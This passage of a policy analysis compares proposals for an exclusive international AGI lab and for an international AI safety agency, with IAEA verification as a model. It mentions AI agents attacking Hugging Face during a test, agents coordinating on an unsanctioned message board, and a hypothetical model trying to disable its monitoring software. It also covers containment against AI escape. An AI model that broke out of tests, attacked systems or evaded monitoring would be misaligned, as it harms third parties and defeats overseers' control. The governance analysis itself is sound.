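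The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that obeyed the treaty, half split equally and half by population, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or choosing the company to build it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the United States could block them but would need partners to approve them.

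This arithmetic is incomplete because companies would get no votes for their shares. If companies bought all 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 points out of 77, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. It would have the same majority at the start, before the project had sold any of the 23%. Only the need for six founders would then restrain it, and the draft treaty in Forethought's newsletter omits that condition. A finished treaty would have to restore the condition or fix the American vote at 52%.

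The model for this structure is Intelsat, a consortium that governments created in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. The United States led the technology and began with about 61% of the shares. Forethought concludes from Intelsat that a small group can reach agreement quickly, and that members other than the United States could win concessions without very credible threats. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and permanent ones took effect in 1973. Forethought would likewise have the lab's members renegotiate within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But a country that controlled most of the world's only AGI would have much less reason to give up power than a country with a lead in satellites.

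China's role is harder to settle. Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning but thinks the group cannot put off the question of China for long. Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that both countries jointly back the world's best AI lab. Their plan would address the rivalry directly, but it would first require agreement between two governments that have little trust in each other.

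### How the lab would guard its models

MAGIC's staff would work in one of the most secure facilities on Earth, where sensitive systems would have no internet connection. Hausenloy and colleagues propose background checks, monitoring of employees' private lives and separate teams that know little of one another's work. Anyone who leaked classified information could go to prison, and former staff could not join a similar project. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral, stable host country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

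Cass-Beggs and colleagues use Biosafety Level 4 laboratories as their precedent. Scientists in these labs study the deadliest pathogens behind airlocks and in pressurised suits. The labs are designed on the assumption that the material inside is dangerous to staff as well as to the public, which is also true of an AI system that might escape its operators' control. But unlike a pathogen, an AI model may be meant for people around the world to use over the internet. To allow that, the lab would have to open a connection to the outside, through which the model could escape. MAGIC would avoid this at first by releasing only scientific results.

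The main threat in Forethought's design is a member government. After the project had built AGI, the United States might seize the data centres on its territory, which would hold half of the project's compute. To guard against this, each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted model, and six would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. Forethought mentions Shamir's secret sharing, a method that hides a key as one point on a curve. Each founder would know a different point on the curve, which would be a polynomial of degree five. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five leave every possible key equally likely.

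The method protects a stored model better than one in use. The lab must unlock a model to run it, and whoever controls the data centre might then copy it. Some chips can keep data encrypted while they work, but when Brundage wrote, their protected areas were too small for a full-size model. He therefore proposes starting with years of joint work on secure chips and data centres, well before anyone pools their best models.

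Forethought also proposes kill switches that would let each founding country's leaders shut down the data centres. These would not stop a government that had already copied the model elsewhere, and a single founder might use them under pressure from a rival power. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse the kill switches. In that case, it suggests that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

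### What companies and other countries would get

Under MAGIC, companies could keep making specialised products, such as software that reads medical scans or detects fraud, but would have to stop developing advanced general models. The treaty would require cloud-computing providers to block large training runs, and Hausenloy and colleagues point out that providers already track the size of their customers' jobs. MAGIC's own researchers would start with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If they failed, they would stop and wait for new ideas.

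Under Forethought's proposal, the project would hire one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its AI. Other companies could buy shares but would have to give up frontier training unless the project approved it. Hiring existing companies would keep experienced teams together, but it would also give companies a strong reason to race for the lead before the founders chose a contractor.

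In Brundage's version, companies would merge gradually while they kept working. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a rival might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Each could also make its promise conditional on enough others joining. No company would have to take a large risk all at once, but each would keep most of its compute outside the project for a long time and could use it to keep racing. Companies might join because they expected harsher regulation or nationalisation if they didn't. Brundage thinks governments would probably have to give them special permission under competition law, and he leaves open how they would make money from shared inventions.

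The plans also differ over how to share the benefits. MAGIC would first share discoveries, such as new medicines, because letting one more country use a discovery costs little or nothing. Brundage would offer online access to the best system, with limits on use, and weaker versions that people could run themselves. Forethought would give countries "in good standing" some of the profits, paid access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. To qualify, a country would have to stay below the training limit and not attack members. Cass-Beggs and colleagues make a good case for settling these terms early, since governments will agree more readily to redistribute a windfall before anyone knows who will receive it.

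### Would a monopoly make AI safer?

The argument for an exclusive lab rests on four premises:

1. Competition makes developers cut safety.
2. A single project would remove the competition.
3. People could govern that project well enough.
4. States would accept it.

Competition plausibly harms safety, but supporters of this claim argue from incentives and give few documented cases. Hausenloy and colleagues note that connecting a model to the internet and giving it more compute makes it riskier and easier to sell, so a cautious developer loses business. Brundage adds that the leading companies are so close in ability that none has much room to slow down, and that the best security or safety engineer can help only one of them. But competition also encourages some safety work, because customers avoid products that misbehave. Forethought has grown more hesitant about an international project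 partly because it now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be more likely to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

An exclusive lab would also face dangers that don't come from competition. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, and an exclusive lab would have to run similar tests. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, removing the lab's rivals would not solve that problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes that governments postpone superintelligence everywhere, potentially for decades, until proper safeguards exist. It notes that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. MAGIC might have a similar effect, because it would halt if its researchers could not prove a model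 safe. Forethought's project, by contrast, would eventually build superintelligence.

A monopoly would help most by giving its members more time to deal with dangerous AI. Forethought expects AI systems to eventually do much of the work of improving AI, and believes that pausing for even a few months during that period could be hugely valuable. But its proposed project would first speed up progress, paying for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead to pause later. Brundage also expects faster progress once companies pool their chips and secrets, and accepts that outsiders would limit how long the project could slow down. Under both plans, dangerous AI would arrive sooner, but there would be more control over it when it did. If the lead proved short, members would have brought the danger forward and gained little time to deal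 with it.

### Could anyone govern the only lab?

The most serious objection to an exclusive lab is that whoever controlled the only superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else. To address this, Brundage proposes centralising the technology but spreading decisions about it widely. Governments and the public would help set rules for how the AI behaves and how much risk to accept. Riskier steps would need approval from more people, much as American states must ratify changes to the constitution. Randomly chosen members of the public might make some decisions, since they would have no rival AI project to protect.

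Forethought argues that each country in a coalition would fear domination by the others and so would insist on checks, and that would-be autocrats are unlikely to lead most democracies at once. The project would also forbid its AI from being loyal to a single country or person. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards inside the organisation: specialist auditors, a risk team separate from the managers it assesses, and plans for responding to an internal seizure of power.

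These safeguards would matter a great deal if the alternative were a monopoly run by the American government alone. But an exclusive lab would still concentrate more power than several well-regulated companies, as Forethought acknowledges. Control of the machines also matters more than formal votes. A majority of governments could outvote the lab's directors, but the directors would know what the AI could do and might be able to use it before the vote.

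A single lab would also be a single point of failure, because a spy would need to penetrate only one organisation and a mistaken theory of safety could go unchallenged. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a state-level attacker could spend years recruiting staff at every level, tampering with hardware and studying a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the models inside. Brundage proposes that outside specialists regularly test the defences by attacking them, and that technical secrets be divided among teams so that one leaker could reveal only some of them. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction. That would restore some variety of thought, but each additional site would also need guarding. An agreement that included the most capable rivals would help more, because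 they would have less reason to steal.

If strict secrecy stops scientists from talking to outsiders, the public has to trust the lab's claims about safety, and countries outside the project may assume that it is building weapons. Brundage would keep model weights secret but make the project itself public, protect whistleblowers and give outside scientists controlled access to the best models. Outsiders should be able to learn who can change the AI's goals, and members should replace leaders who mislead them. He admits that dividing secrets among teams could make the project too hard for outsiders to trust, and that it might then have to stop dividing them and rely on its advantage in chips.

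The lab could also become a slow and ineffective bureaucracy. Brundage would let companies do whatever they do better, such as making chips, and would plan in advance how to wind the project down if it failed. That would be difficult after years of exclusivity, because the companies that might take over would no longer have teams building frontier AI.

### Would states accept it?

Hausenloy and colleagues do not examine whether MAGIC is politically feasible. They imagine the United States and a few other countries imposing national bans first and then building a treaty on them. Because those bans would cover most advanced development, the early members would give up a great deal before any other country had agreed.

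Forethought lists more reasons for the United States to join. The country would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips, while still controlling most decisions. Its partners could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or to sell to China instead. Forethought admits that such threats are far outside current politics. It expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe superintelligence is close, but it thinks American leaders are more likely to compare AI to electricity or the internet. In that case the main attraction would be cost-sharing, which seems a weak reason to give eight other governments the power to switch off American data centres.

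An exclusive AI lab would also face the Baruch Plan's problem of which side should act first. Brundage, who disagrees with much of a separate campaign for a "Baruch Plan for AI", says AI differs from the nuclear case because it began in private companies rather than in a weapons programme, and because its supply chain is easier to control. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of one essential chip-making machine, whereas North Korea built nuclear weapons on a comparatively small budget. His plan also avoids some of the conflict over who acts first by starting with security work that would be useful even if the merger never happened. But the largest concession still comes last, when countries and companies give up their separate frontier projects, and small early steps do little to show that they would agree to it.

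### A training run outside the agreement

Suppose a government outside the treaty starts a training run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations on 300,000 H100s. At the rate above, the run would take a little over six months. It would pass MAGIC's limit in less than two and a half hours and Forethought's after about 96 days. Suppose also that the treaty's members detect the run on the first day, although that is technically difficult.

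Hausenloy and colleagues propose that members refuse to sell the country AI chips, chip designs or the equipment to make them. This could stop it from building a larger data centre, but the 300,000 existing chips would keep working. Members would also have no power over cloud providers in a country that had not signed. MAGIC's founders would therefore have to impose export controls years before the run started, on countries that had not yet done anything wrong.

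The board in Forethought's proposal could declare that the country was no longer in good standing. This counts as a major decision, so it needs two-thirds of the votes. The country would lose its profits from the project, its access to the project's models and all AI-related trade with members. These are heavy penalties for a country that wants to coexist with the project, but a government that expected to have its own AGI in six months might accept them. The country would also lose members' promise not to use AI against its sovereignty, which would give it even more reason to finish its AGI. The project's larger training runs are meant to keep the project ahead even if the country succeeds.

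Under Brundage's plan, the run might be entirely legal, especially in the early years. Members would monitor it through espionage and other surveillance, and might use their own AI to search public information for signs of secret work, such as scientists who suddenly stop publishing. Otherwise they would rely on their lead. Brundage expects the project to absorb ideas from the rest of the world while letting few out, so its chips would achieve more than the same number elsewhere. He acknowledges that this may not be enough if some level of ability, such as designing a new biological weapon, is dangerous in anyone's hands. To prepare for that, he would use the project's AI to strengthen society's defences.

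Under the 2024 framework, experts would assess the risk of the planned system. If they placed it in the tier reserved for the joint lab, a member government would have to stop the training run, and a separate agency would monitor whether it did. A country that had not signed would have no such duty, so Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the rules to eventually apply to every country. The 2025 design adds contingency measures for the lab to identify and respond to global security threats from advanced AI development.

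None of these measures would reliably stop a training run that had already begun on chips the country owned. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a specialist division to prepare for a rival's AGI project, so that governments would already have a response planned. Beyond trade penalties, members could offer the country better terms for joining, sabotage the data centre or threaten force. Forethought lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres among the threats that other countries might make against the United States if it built AGI alone, and an exclusive lab's members could have to decide whether to make similar threats against an outsider.

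## What would an international AI safety agency have the power to do?

An exclusive lab depends on a ban that would stop today's frontier developers from building frontier AI. A safety agency could let them continue under supervision, so governments would have less to give up at the start. The protection it offered would depend on its powers, and people who call for an "IAEA for AI" often have different powers in mind.

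### Six powers an agency might have

The mildest power is setting standards. An agency's experts would specify how developers should test, secure and monitor their models, but the standards would be binding only in countries that made them law.

Testing before release goes further, because outsiders examine the model itself. The agency's staff, or evaluators it approves, would look for dangerous abilities, such as writing malicious software, and for signs that the model deceives its users. The results depend heavily on access, since an evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product learns less than one who can also study a version without its safety filters. Britain's AI Security Institute has no right to test models, nor the stronger right to block their release.

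An incident registry is a central record of serious failures and near misses. If a developer reported that an agent had escaped from a test, for example, other developers could check their own systems for the same weakness. The founders of a registry would have to decide who must report, how quickly, and who may read the reports. Companies will probably report more frankly if the record is confidential, but the public can't hold them to account without access to it.

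Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it trains or sells a model. A licence might cover the developer, as a banking licence does, or each product, as a medicine's approval does. Testing becomes licensing if developers can legally sell only models that pass.

Inspectors would visit data centres and offices to check what developers had declared, for example by counting chips or reading the logs of training runs. They could inspect sites only in countries that let them in, and they might miss undeclared sites.

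The agency's strongest power would be to order a developer to slow down or stop, such as by pausing a training run or withdrawing a model already on sale. The IAEA relies on the UN Security Council for enforcement, and the United States and China each have a veto there. If an AI agency also relied on the Council to enforce its orders, it could not count on action against developers in either country.

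### Who proposed what in 2026

In May, OpenAI supported a US-led global governance body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. On 2 July, Sam Altman called for a US-led forum of governments and independent technical experts in the *Financial Times*.

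Four days later, Chesterman and Hall (2026), two academics who had served on the UN's advisory body on AI, objected that Altman had left out the United Nations. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, they proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build their own regulators, and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. They mainly argue that most countries cannot meaningfully regulate frontier AI and will end up importing rules that others wrote. They would start with a coalition of willing states, scientists, civil society groups and companies, because waiting for every government to agree would mean doing nothing. Countries such as Britain, India, Japan and the Gulf states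 could begin without the United States and China, which would have to join eventually.

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, contains the most detailed plan. It proposes an American body that might later inspire international standards, although headlines described a global watchdog. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and companies would provide most of its funding. It would classify any model that scored above a threshold on its chosen benchmarks as frontier-class. Developers would share these models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable,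 frontier-class models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 first signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Anews reported that Norway's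 prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA.

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for something narrower in an open letter on 13 October about models capable of cyberattacks. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), drawing on Reuters, says they want an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually be public. Developers would at first keep frontier models air-gapped (physically cut off from outside networks), and independent overseers would watch the work.

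UN secretary-general António Guterres made the last proposal of the autumn at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. He asked member states to draw up a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* quotes him describing it as a structure on which countries could build their own safety arrangements.

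| Proposal | Powers | Members | Legal force | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | Benchmarks; information sharing; coordination on high-risk uses | Leading governments, with the US in charge and China included | A formal framework, with no stated means of enforcement | None stated |
| Chesterman and Hall, July | Common standards for tests and incident reports; help for national regulators | Willing states and other groups first, eventually all states | No universal treaty at the start | None; the work is continuous |
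| Hassabis, July | Standards; tests before release; possibly a coordinated slowdown | An American body that reviews labs from any country | Voluntary, later a condition of entry to the US market | A benchmark score, followed by a planned release |
| Norway and Finland, September | Standards; verification; convening states | UN member states | Open to negotiation | Capability thresholds that nobody has yet set |
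| Scientists' letter, October | Containment standards; incident registry | Not settled | Formal oversight, because the signatories think voluntary promises inadequate | Work on a cyber-capable model, or a significant incident |
| Guterres, November | Common approaches to testing and incident reports; independent oversight | UN member states | A framework that is not a treaty | None stated |

None of the six proposers explicitly gives an agency the right to enter a data centre or order a company to stop. The Norwegian and Finnish wording on verification could cover inspections, as Støre's comparison with the IAEA implies. But an institution could also "enable" verification just by approving the evaluators who carry it out. Hassabis writes of coordinating a slowdown, which suggests that the labs would agree to it.

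The clearest power in the table is to keep a model off the American market, and it would belong to a body that one government could set up alone. The bodies proposed for all UN members would have much less to enforce. This fits Ho and colleagues' expectation that agreement becomes harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. A coalition like the one Chesterman and Hall describe might avoid this problem by starting with few members, but most of the companies it wants to oversee would be outside those members' territory. Its main leverage would be the companies' wish to sell in member countries.

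Hassabis's trigger is a benchmark, which measures ability directly, unlike the compute limits in MAGIC and Forethought's project. But nobody can run a benchmark until a model exists, so it cannot prevent a dangerous training run, and developers can train a model to do well on a familiar test without making it better in general. Hassabis would reduce the problem of familiar tests by having the body write private ones and update them, perhaps every quarter. He would also update the thresholds as AI improves. If the body raised them each time the best models improved, a model that could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers might fall below the threshold a year later while remaining just as useful to the criminal. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would avoid this, but it would bring more and more developers under review.

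### One release under two designs

Suppose an American company plans to release a model on 1 June 2028. The model is very good at finding security flaws, and during an internal test it tried to disable the software monitoring it.

Under Hassabis's plan, the company would run the body's benchmarks, and the model would count as frontier-class because of its score on security tasks. The company would hand the model over on 2 May at the earliest, since 30 days is the maximum. Specialists would then test its ability to carry out cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and look for attempts to get round its safeguards. American national laboratories would help with anything related to national security. The specialists might find, for example, that the model could break into a type of software that many banks use.

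In the plan's voluntary phase, the company could release the model on 1 June anyway and suffer only embarrassment. In the later mandatory phase, it could not deploy the model in the United States until the model passed. The requirement would apply only to deployment in the American market, so the company might still offer the model in another country or use it privately to write its own software. If someone discovered another serious flaw after release, the company would work with the body to fix it.

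The Norwegian-Finnish design would also require the company to let independent evaluators test the model before release. This requirement would bind the company only if a government with authority over it had written it into law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. If the United States did not join, an American company could refuse the evaluators and lose, at most, its sales in the countries that had passed such a law.

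If the United States had joined, the evaluators would find that the model could attack banks, the institution would confirm that this crossed a threshold, and member states would meet. The signatories have not said what a meeting could decide. Ministers might issue a joint warning, ask for a delay, or fail to agree while the company released the model on schedule. Unlike the body Hassabis proposes, the institution would have no stated power to keep the model off any market.

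It could have two advantages, however. A threshold based on ability could apply during training, so states might meet months before June, while the company could still change the model substantially. A 30-day review leaves time to add safeguards but not much more. The meeting would also include countries without frontier developers. Kenya signed the appeal, and a bank in Nairobi might run the same vulnerable software as a bank in New York, but under Hassabis's plan the Kenyan government would have no formal say in the release.

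The designs could be combined so that Hassabis's specialists would run the tests and the institution would have to call its members after a bad result. He hopes an American framework would lead to international agreement, and a shared threshold would be a practical place to start.

Neither design gives much protection during the earlier stages of development. A review in the month before a release comes too late to prevent an accident during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack. Hassabis would encourage labs to maintain strong internal security but would not require a review of it. To close this gap, the 400 scientists ask every organisation that develops or tests cyber-capable models to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work out a formal system. Containment would also limit safety research, because developers cannot fully learn how an agent would behave on the internet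 while keeping it offline. They would have to connect it at some point, and the standard would need to specify when.

### The case against a new agency

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures, such as September's White House accord. The president vowed that month never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Supporters of this approach can point to its speed, since the companies made their commitments without waiting for a treaty or for Congress, which had yet to pass meaningful federal AI legislation by July. Hassabis, too, would begin with voluntary reviews. But a company can break a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

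In practice, the administration has been less consistent than that preference suggests. It took a hands-off approach until the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). It then pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to delay the wide release of their latest models, and both did. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* reported that the delays seemed to surprise other countries that rely on American technology, and led to talks between the EU and Washington about access. So the government has slowed releases without publishing criteria or consulting the foreign governments affected. Hassabis told Bloomberg, which supplied the article, that such ad hoc arrangements were not very sustainable.

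For a while in July, Hassabis's plan seemed to have a chance in Washington. Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis had wanted the new body to be operating before the end of the year. In September, the White House instead produced an accord under which each company has its own external auditor, with no common body to test their models.

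Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, objects for a different reason. She told Reuters in October that the bloc's AI Act was enough to address the risks from rogue AI systems. Unlike every proposal in the table, the Act is already law, and the AI Office can enforce it against foreign companies that sell in Europe. That makes it a serious alternative for Europeans, but it does much less for Kenya or Barbados. It also does not cover a model that its developer has never placed on the European market, even if that model escapes from a test and attacks a European company.

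AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, also wants governments to use existing law, but it thinks they have been far too gentle. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that politicians have lost control of companies rather than of a technology. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on undisturbed meanwhile. He wants the EU and the American government to enforce European legislation and the laws against computer attacks now, and believes that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' recklessness. This is a strong argument against waiting for an agency but a weaker one against having one, because prosecutors act after the damage, and an agreed standard of containment would help a court decide whether a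 company had been reckless.

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who has long doubted that the technology poses an existential risk, regards the recent incidents as engineering failures. On this view, governments need competent engineering more than a new institution to contain superhuman machines. Some evidence supports him, since better isolation might have prevented the breaches in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, whatever the models were inclined to do. But faulty isolation does not easily explain everything in METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents used an unsanctioned message board and joined in. Even a pure engineering failure can justify a regulator, as it does in aviation. If LeCun is right, the scientists' containment standards would address the actual problem, and there would be less reason to give an agency power to limit how capable models become.

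Other industry leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, oppose any slowdown and favour continued investment and rapid development, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. An agency that could order a pause would conflict with that position, though one that only set standards or collected incident reports would not have to.

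### What governments have agreed

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September, up from three in 2017. None of the agreements governments had reached by December creates an international safety agency.

The Paris Call for AI Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November at a meeting of about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, is the agreement that comes closest to the work of an agency. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes its contents. Governments, developers and researchers promised to create a common framework to evaluate the most advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and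 loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository and improve early warnings about serious incidents. Developers also agreed to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

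These voluntary commitments cover standards, testing and incident reports. Developers would keep control of the means of shutting down their models. The French presidency's announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Signatories will use an existing network of national AI institutes for some evaluations, and will only study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Macron said in a video message, reported by dpa-AFX, that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by the time of the Bridgetown summit. He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles before entering a market. If large economies required this, the Paris Call would gain some force without an agency, just as Hassabis's tests would become binding if access to American customers depended on them.

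Support for the Norwegian-Finnish appeal had also grown to 32 states and the European Commission by the time of the summit. The endorsements commit governments to exploring an institution, but they would still have to negotiate its thresholds, testing rules and relationship to the United Nations.

The United States and China have a separate arrangement. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, a quick explanation through the channel might keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as a deliberate attack. But the two governments have not set up a body that could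 test either country's models, and other states have no part in the talks.

The United Nations has two new AI institutions, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel, but neither is a regulator. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025) reports that the General Assembly set up the Dialogue in August 2025 for governments and others to deliberate. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel presented its first report. Guterres told the delegates, in remarks published by the UN, that the panel's 40 experts serve independently of any government or company. The panel can supply an agency with evidence, but it cannot require developers to provide any.

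The hosts of the Bridgetown discussions issued a Call to Action. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that this is not an agreement and contains no firm financial pledges. The newspaper found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to Guterres's framework. The discussions left out military AI, although Guterres repeated his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons.

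Much of the summit concerned countries that are unlikely ever to host a frontier developer. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, so a warning from an international registry might reach a government with nobody to act on it. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that Guterres, in his opening speech, asked for compatible national approaches rather than a single one, and for help so that countries could test AI in their own conditions. Local tests matter partly because models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, as a member of the UN's scientific panel told the summit.

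Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and co-host, wanted firmer powers for buyers. She said a lab should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to switch off any AI system it bought, as a condition of the purchase. A small country could write such a clause into its own contracts without waiting for an agency. On its own, it would have trouble persuading a large supplier to agree, which is a practical reason for countries to negotiate together. The clause would also not cover agents the country had not bought.

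Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit his one-year deadline. Britain may provide another opening, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a main focus of the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. British and Norwegian ministers have also committed to explore ways of working together on AI testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. But even governments that want closer cooperation may not support a single regulator. After the Paris meeting, the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more technical exchanges on risk but stressed that states could choose different ways of overseeing models.

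## Could the agency detect and stop violations?

The phrase "IAEA for AI" conflates detecting violations with stopping them. The IAEA detects violations itself but leaves nearly all enforcement to governments. People who want a similar agency for AI therefore need to say who would enforce its rules.

### How IAEA safeguards work

A government with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA, and inspectors check the declaration. They count items such as fuel rods and containers of uranium powder, measure the contents, and go through the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. Between visits, seals and cameras make it hard to move anything unnoticed. For highly enriched uranium, inspectors aim to detect within a month the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, as the IAEA reminded Iran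 in July 2025.

This accounting cannot catch material that a government never declared, so inspectors also need to know whether a declaration is complete. Many of their powers to check this come from the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that VCDNP's *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* describes as voluntary. Under the protocol, inspectors can usually visit a relevant location at 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples outside the declared sites, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards. In October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year and had drawn conclusions about 179 states (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

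Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors who find a violation report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the violation and reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency itself can cut off its assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and suspend the state's membership rights. A government determined to build a bomb could tolerate all three penalties. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but only with nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

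Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that the Board can report a state when the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons, without proving that anyone is making one, because inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb. By 2022 the Board had found six states non-compliant: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. An AI agency would need a similar rule, or a developer could avoid an adverse finding by refusing to let inspectors in.

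### Which of the IAEA's tools would work for AI?

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes. She looked for an equivalent of each for the development of AI models and for the compute behind them. She then asked how technically complex the equivalent would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing and able to introduce it, and whether introducing it would take a year or decades. She gave her three worked examples different ratings.

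| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Who could introduce it | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database of public information about nuclear programmes, updated twice a day | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | Independent researchers, without anyone's consent | High |
| A scheme for states to report more than they have to | Extra reports from developers on misuse, safety tests and outside audits | Developers, if they choose | Medium |
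| An itemised list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | An international body with power to demand it | Low |

Krawec rates how easily each tool could be introduced, not how well it would catch a cheat. Researchers could start the database soon, but a company with something to hide would try to keep it out of public sources. Voluntary reports have the same weakness. The hardware list is closest to the IAEA's material accounting, but it scores low because no organisation has the authority to require it. An agency with that authority would remove the main obstacle Krawec identifies.

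Of the tools used in nuclear inspections, those that measure radioactivity are the least applicable to AI. A trace of enriched uranium on a swab can reveal secret nuclear work, but a training run leaves no comparable residue. Data centres give off heat, and Krawec suggests studying whether thermal images could show how much energy they use. But even a good estimate would not show what the chips were calculating.

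The way the IAEA combines its tools may be a more useful lesson. Its analysts compare what a state reports with what inspectors find and with information from other sources, and Krawec thinks this cross-checking is what makes the system work. An AI agency could compare a company's declared chip count with shipping records and the site's electricity use. Inspectors could use mismatches to decide where to look, though a mismatch would not prove a violation.

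### Why monitor compute, and what would that miss?

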